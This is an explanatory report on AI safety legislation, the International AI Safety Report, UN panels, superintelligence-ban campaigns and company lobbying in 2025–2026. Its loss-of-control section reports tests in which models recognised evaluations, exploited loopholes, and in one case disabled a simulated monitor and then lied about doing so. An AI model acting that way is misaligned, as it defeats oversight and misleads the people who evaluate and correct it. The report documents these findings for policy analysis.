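The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines losing control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, and does the same for unauthorised access to its weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack under this definition.

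The licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the bill sets no upper limit on that risk, someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could use this standard to justify a considerable chance of disaster. But a verifier has a reason to be strict. It can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

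A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, a power that neither SB 53 nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives anyone. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order another 90. The secretary could renew the final order only by finding again that the danger was imminent. A company that disobeyed an order would owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

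The secretary could ignore a verifier's warning, and might not use the power at all under a president who did not believe in the danger. The bill would also make these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but it could also limit a president's response to an emergency that the drafters had not foreseen.

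The computing threshold would also become a more serious limit over time, because federal officials could raise it but not lower it. If a developer learned to train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, the law would not cover that model until Congress amended it.

### What would happen to state laws

According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's ban on "new substantive obligations" in disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still choose to receive companies' reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

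The section on state laws in the July text sets no end date for the preemption, so the states would have to persuade Congress to give the power back. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the preemption would last three years, but that limit comes from the June draft.

The section may block fewer state laws than its sponsors intended. California's whistleblower protections, a kill switch requirement, and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in the state's vetoed SB 1047, are not rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports, so a court might decide that states could keep or pass them. The word "new" could also narrow the section, since California could argue that SB 53's obligations already existed when Congress acted.

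### Where the bills stopped

A bill on advanced AI can fail at many points without anyone voting against it. In both chambers, a committee chair normally decides whether the committee will debate and amend a bill, a step called a markup. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the latest action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as its referral to Cruz's committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act similarly pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

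In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity, and more members of Congress took up the subject. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote, citing recent hacks by AI agents. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted to "firm it up".

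Republican leaders in Congress were not persuaded. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on developing AI. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act would impose one. Johnson also signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, which lasted until after the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, thought no proposal was far enough along for a vote and pointed to a crowded schedule. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

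Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so his opposition gave Republican leaders a good reason not to spend floor time on a bill he might veto. It also made supporting such a bill politically risky for Republicans who needed his endorsement.

The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote or the usual 60-vote hurdle, if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this on 16 September with a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. Two weeks later, a Republican objected and blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.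 According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

### The talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz had joined them. Their bill had the best chance of reaching the floor because Thune controlled the schedule. They had not published a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. If this was the same bill, as seems likely, Cruz had gone in a year from offering companies exemptions to discussing a federal power to block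 their models.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. Her position made it harder for Cruz to get the bipartisan agreement he said he needed for a markup.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

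### After the November elections

After Democrats won both chambers, AI became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan they could begin on their first day. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he calls for outside evaluation of models, suggests a select committee on AI, and asks senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build better versions of themselves. None of the bills in the table proposes such a ban.

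Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, hold developers liable for the risks they create and set up a joint committee of both chambers, as reported by Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also promised action on electricity costs and export controls, and promises made to win a colleague's vote are easy to make. Still, he thought that AI safety could help him win the job that controls the Senate's schedule. In the House, Ted Lieu had already pressed Democratic leaders to create a select committee if they won.

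The new majority will not be able to enact these ideas alone. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator voted. The FRONTIER Act has equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, so it is a more realistic starting point than a Democratic bill, although Trahan herself said that it should "just be the start".

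By 5 December 2026 none of the bills in the table had become law. No federal statute required frontier developers to have their models tested, hire an auditor or report a loss of control, so the binding duties of this kind came from state law. Congress had done more about sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act became law in 2025, and in January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting victims sue people who make or share such images, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

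## The International AI Safety Report after the summits changed course

Legislators who want rules on catastrophic risk need some idea of how likely it is, and few can judge that for themselves. In 2023 the governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a scientific report that would help, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it. Later summits turned to other subjects and the United States stopped backing the project, but Bengio's team kept publishing.

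### How the writers work

The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that Britain agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

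More than 30 people write the report from existing research, and outside specialists check their early drafts. Governments take part through an expert panel. Each supporting country nominates one member, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel, senior academics, companies and civil society groups all review a full draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments cannot veto any of the text.

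The International AI Safety Report's stated aim is to inform policy, and it recommends none. This probably makes it easier for countries that treat AI very differently, such as China, Britain and Saudi Arabia, to nominate members to its panel. The panel members do not endorse any policy either, and the report carries a disclaimer that its contents may not reflect the views of the governments that supported the work.

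The International AI Safety Report describes the difficulties policymakers face but makes no recommendations. It calls the main difficulty the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Singer and colleagues used the same dilemma to defend the modest demands of California's SB 53.

When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion without saying how many hold each view. The January 2025 edition said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity warranted attention. The February 2026 edition described only two groups, those who found it implausible and those who found it likely enough to merit attention. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether opinion changed or the report merged two groups, and ministers can quote whichever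 group suits their government's policy.

The method keeps opposing views in the text. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts. The writers also put an asterisk beside any source published by an AI company, and any preprint if at least half of its authors work for such companies.

### From one annual report to a series

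Bengio's team presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Four publications followed.

| Edition | Date | Subject | Countries on the expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full report | January 2025 | Capabilities, a wide range of risks, technical safeguards | 30, including the US |
| First key update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they meant for risks | 30 |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | 30 |
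| Second full report | February 2026 | Risks from the most capable models | 29, without the US |

The first report was out of date before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note admitting that o3 had done well on a reasoning test he had until recently thought out of reach. He and the two lead writers later explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun to publish shorter updates because AI was advancing so quickly.

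The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. It also found that attackers who tried ten times could still get past a model's defences against malicious instructions about half the time.

The second full report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, but kept chapters on jobs and on people's dependence on AI. Dropping copyright moved the report away from American politicians' concerns, since the issue had mattered a good deal to the moratorium's opponents.

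### Biological weapons

In January 2025 Bengio's team reported that models could write better plans for making pathogens and toxins than experts with PhDs. One OpenAI model correctly answered 15 per cent of questions about releasing a biological weapon, and another launched four months later answered 80 per cent. The team was unsure what these results meant outside a test, because making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, and much of the relevant research is secret.

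By autumn the evidence included the companies' own decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a model with extra safeguards because, after testing it, they could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon.

The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), added results closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Anthropic had run an "uplift study", which compared people using an AI model with people who had only the internet, and found that the model helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier uplift studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models.

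The assessment therefore became more worrying, though mainly because companies could no longer rule out the danger. In the most important experiment, a company studied its own product, and the results of a larger, industry-funded experiment were not yet available. Researchers cannot lawfully test whether a novice could build a real weapon, so they may never get direct evidence.

### Cyberattacks

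The assessment of cyberattacks changed the most. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report described state-backed hackers as exploring AI and noted that models working without guidance could not solve hacking exercises that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. A year later, the report found "strong evidence" that both criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their operations.

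The International AI Safety Report cited a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. An AI company had reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion.

The International AI Safety Report did not conclude that AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. It relied largely on incident reports, which rarely show whether AI affected the outcome, and a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

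The *International AI Safety Report* also said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. That remained true for about five months, until the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. *AISN #79* reported that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Both full reports concluded that current systems could not cause this. The Hugging Face hack does not appear to meet the definition, since nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to regain control of its models.

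The *International AI Safety Report* came to express less confidence in the tests behind such conclusions. Its first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cited a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and produced misleading results. By February 2026, the report stated that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. In one experiment, a model instructed to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done.

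If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence that it is safe. The same problem applies to the other two risks, because companies use similar tests to decide whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons. The length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, although they still failed at long projects in early 2026.

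### Who backed it, and how the summits used it

The second report's panel had 29 countries, the same as the first panel except for the United States, which Bengio confirmed had declined to back the new edition. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the report was backed by "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate but makes the American absence easy to miss. Both updates in late 2025 still counted 30 countries, so either the United States left late or the writers had not revised the number.

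American support for the first edition shows little about Trump's position, because the writers finished it while Joe Biden was still president. The US member of the panel, Saif Khan, worked at the Commerce Department. American academics and companies kept contributing after their government stopped.

The first report was meant to inform the Paris summit. In its foreword, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, the French AI minister, promised that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". But the summit's joint statement left out the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm.

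Kyle himself cited the report two weeks later in his letter to Parliament on the work of the renamed AI Security Institute.

The second edition came out about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that the summit would "showcase" the report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, called safety and security "critical priorities" and said the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were immature. He also tied safety to fair access to computing power and data, which matters more to countries without large AI companies. Neither minister announced a new measure in response to the findings.

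### The United Nations panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington wrote that its 40 members would serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and report every year. According to UN News (2026), they serve in a personal capacity, and their role is scientific, not regulatory.

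The United States opposed this panel too. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven subjects, which include the economy, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security. The report covers much of what Bengio's team had dropped. The panel also came closer to giving advice. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, it found that AI needs stronger independent evaluation and common standards, partly because companies do many of the safety assessments themselves.

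All 193 UN members met in Geneva that month to discuss AI governance, with the panel's findings before them, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). This audience is far larger than the group of 29 countries that backed the other report.

The two bodies are not fully independent of each other, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. In the press release for the panel's preliminary report, he warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. He has also signed public calls for limits on AI. A government that distrusts him therefore has a reason to distrust both bodies, though his views do not make their findings wrong.

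### Why the report survived

One explanation is that the International AI Safety Report was not binding. Governments did not have to approve the text, and it made no recommendations that they could be accused of ignoring. A country could nominate an expert and do nothing about loss of control, so the 29 names are weak evidence that governments were worried.

That does not fully explain why the United States left. The Trump administration declined to back a document that contained no policy, then voted against a UN panel that had no power to regulate. It may have thought an official account of the dangers would encourage regulation, or objected to international bodies in general.

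A more favourable interpretation is that Bengio's team kept a shared account of the risks available for governments that would want one later. Kyle's letter fits this interpretation, but he used the report to defend work Britain was already doing. A government that adopted a costly rule and cited the findings as its reason would be a better example. Until a government does so, the report's survival is better evidence that an institution from 2023 persisted than that governments had changed course.

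By summer 2026 the US government was collecting its own evidence about dangerous models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, reported that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Hiscott and colleagues also noted that the White House announced a framework for such evaluations in August but decided not to publish it. American officials needed to know what a particular model could do before its release, and a review of research that ended in December 2025 could not provide that information.

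## The calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence

Yoshua Bengio recommended no policies in the International AI Safety Report, but in autumn 2025 he signed two public statements that did recommend them. The first called for governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross, and the second called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither had legal force or required much of the people who signed.

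### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They asked governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

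The organisers use "red line" to mean a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some examples on their website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, limit how people use AI, such as never letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others limit what AI systems can do. They would bar developers from building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

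The organisers endorse none of these examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, but the signatories agreed only that some red lines should exist. The organisers imagine a treaty that governments would write into national law, with an international body to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. They suggested a smaller step for the end of 2026, either a UN resolution or a ministerial statement, to start negotiations.

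The Global Call for AI Red Lines' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By 2026 the campaign's website listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Some signatories held power, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, signed as an organisation.

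### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. It has no deadline and does not address any particular government or name anyone to judge whether the conditions have been met.

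The first condition would require someone to decide which scientists count. Those employed by AI companies know the most about the newest models but have a financial interest in building the next ones. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wants independent experts to judge, but they also disagree about how likely loss of control is, as Bengio's team had reported. If "broad" means nearly everyone, a few dissenters could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, but if it means a majority, the prohibition could end while many experts still expected a disaster.

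The second condition does not specify whose support is needed. A superintelligence built in California would affect people everywhere, but the institute's accompanying poll covered only the United States. A poll, an election and a vote in a legislature could also produce different results. The condition still adds something to the first, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could put most people out of work or give its owners enormous power, and the public might reasonably refuse it for those reasons.

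Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition well, but the second would keep the prohibition in place for as long as the public objected, even if the safety measures were adequate.

### Who signed and who did not

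Campaigners had published two well-known letters about advanced AI in 2023. The table compares them with the statements of 2025.

| | Demand | Signatures | Heads of leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 33,700 | Elon Musk, who launched xAI that year |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of prominent people | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) |
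| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people at launch, more than 300 by 2026 | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until both conditions hold | 71,390 by late July 2026 | None named at launch |

The launch announcement for the October statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now appears on the institute's website under a later date. It names none of the four company heads who had signed in 2023. One company head who did sign was the chief executive of Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, according to *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

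The American company heads may still have been worried about AI even though they did not sign the October statement. Signing it would have committed them to oppose something that several of their companies were openly trying to build, whereas the May 2023 statement had required no commitment. Musk's absence is more revealing, because he had supported an immediate pause in March 2023.

The new signatories came mostly from politics, the armed forces and religion. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the highest-ranking US military officer under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. The clergy included the friar Paolo Benanti and two evangelicals, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore.

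Some of these people had already spoken publicly about the subject, though they were new to the institute's letters. Moore had led the evangelical letter to Trump in May 2025, and his comment on the October statement repeats that letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines almost word for word. Mark Beall, who had testified to Congress in June about a race toward superintelligence, also gave the institute a supportive quotation. The list is good evidence that concern had spread across American politics since 2023, but weaker evidence that it was still spreading in October. Rice and Mullen had left office long before, so their signatures did not commit any government.

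Signatures came quickly at first and then more slowly. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* counted more than 800 public figures at the launch, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* counted more than 2,000 people in all. Within days the total was 32,214, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary by a supporter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000, over two-thirds of the July 2026 total of 71,390. The July 2026 total includes 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

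### The poll released with the statement

The institute's poll, described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, a larger sample than in many national surveys. Its margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

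In the main result, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides this group into 30 per cent who said nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Only 5 per cent wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible.

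The 64 per cent is a much better measure of opposition than Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which he based on the 5 per cent figure. Bryson Gillette counted 16 per cent as content with development under current conditions, including people who would leave it to normal business processes. About 11 per cent of the sample therefore neither asked for a race nor objected to companies building the technology. Another 16 per cent gave ambiguous answers.

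Even that figure depends on the questions asked alongside it. Two-thirds of respondents called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but about as many called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop it. When the pollsters asked about approaches to regulation one at a time, many people evidently supported incompatible policies. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73 per cent support, and an immediate pause had 64 per cent. Regulating AI like ordinary software was the third most popular approach.

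A campaign that pays for a poll also chooses its questions and has a reason to publish only favourable results. The closest independent check from 2025 is a summer survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It found bipartisan majority support for a narrower measure, a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which is one of the red-lines campaign's examples.

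In a later poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Most voters seem to want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe, and to accept a ban mainly when the only alternative is no regulation.

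### Would a ban be vague or dangerous?

Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the October statement counterproductive. He gave his reasons in a debate with Tegmark, and Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball first objected that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any workable definition would also cover useful systems. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, wrote better code than any person and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous.

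Ball also argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he said, only a group with official permission could do that research. This monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel", might itself be dangerous. He also doubted that countries would cooperate on a ban. Sriram Krishnan, then at the White House, endorsed Ball's criticism and described the statement as a call to stop AI.

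Supporters replied that a statement of values can come before a plan. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Tegmark pointed out that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

In the debate, Tegmark proposed a law requiring developers of powerful AI systems to convince independent experts that a system would not escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. The law would not mention superintelligence. He compared it to the rule that a company must calculate a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown, and show that the risk is low enough, before starting to build.

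Ball replied that this was a licensing system, not a ban, and that such a general technology would need a regulator with very broad powers. He argued that businesses and workers threatened by AI would press that regulator to block useful products. But he accepted that lawsuits are a poor remedy for catastrophes, and that the risk of catastrophe can justify government action in advance.

Tegmark's proposal largely solves the problem of definition, but it leaves out the statement's second condition, because experts would decide without asking the public. It also works only if the regulator can act before training, because a dangerous system could escape before its developer applied to release it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution signed the statement but conceded that it would be hard to turn into effective policy and that a ban in only one country would carry competitive risks.

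### What a prohibition could look like

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only with its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

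The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit could produce a model that would once have taken 81 times as many operations, or about 8 × 10^25. That is close to California's threshold for a frontier model.

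The draft treaty supports part of Ball's first objection. Its limit on the number of operations used in training is a hundredth of California's threshold, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many as the treaty would allow. A treaty aimed at superintelligence would therefore stop companies from training new models like those already on sale, but people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

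Scher and colleagues also admit that a government could abuse powers to track chips and monitor researchers. They argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence first might gain unrivalled power, and only one to ten people might control it. That argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

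### Governments and legislatures that took up the demands

The red-lines organisers held six workshops in the six months after their launch and reported contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries. Their list of politicians who support binding international guardrails is less reliable, because it includes JD Vance, who had warned in Paris against excessive regulation, and Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch.

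In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*). The United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, 2026, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*). The campaign may have helped, but these leaders were also responding to incidents that summer, such as the Hugging Face hack.

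The US government rejected the approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. The same week, two of the campaign's organisers asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). By early December, governments had not agreed on red lines. The UN secretary-general was by then asking for safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), a timetable that runs well past the campaign's deadline.

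On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill goes further than the October statement. Its ban is permanent, with no provision for lifting it if scientists and the public are satisfied. It also covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly apply this definition to AI already on sale, the difficulty Ball had predicted.

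Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Senator Hickenlooper asked colleagues in November to consider a narrower ban that covered only recursive self-improvement.

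## What AI company leaders warned of and what they lobbied for

None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though several described much the same dangers in essays and interviews that year. Their companies also lobbied governments, sometimes for rules on those dangers but more often for fewer rules. Lobbying is usually a better guide to a company's priorities than what its leaders say, because successful lobbying changes what the company has to do.

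### Warnings and requests in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The moratorium, California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed later that year. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Company | What its leaders said about severe risk in 2025 | What it asked of governments in 2025 |
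|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" | Relief from state AI laws; voluntary federal testing; a light federal framework |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent | A federal transparency law; no moratorium; SB 53; tighter controls on chip exports |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis worried about misuse and about keeping control of more autonomous systems | Through Google: federal preemption of state rules on frontier models; freedom to train on copyrighted material |
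| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" | The moratorium; protection for openly released models; it refused to sign the EU code |

Company leaders' warnings differed most from their companies' lobbying at OpenAI and Google. The two were more consistent at Meta, which gave the mildest warning and resisted rules the most, and at Anthropic, which sounded the most alarmed and asked for the most regulation. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, signed the EU code, which has a chapter on severe risks, including loss of control. But the AI Act was going to bind them in Europe anyway, and neither wanted American states to impose similar duties.

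### OpenAI and licensing

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. The 2025 bill from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the hearing, sets no standard that a model must pass, so in that respect it would demand less than Altman proposed.

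On 8 May 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He said he could hardly imagine how a company would comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and asked for one light federal framework. In March, OpenAI had already proposed to the White House that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. It argued that those laws slowed American developers but not Chinese ones. In August, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency.

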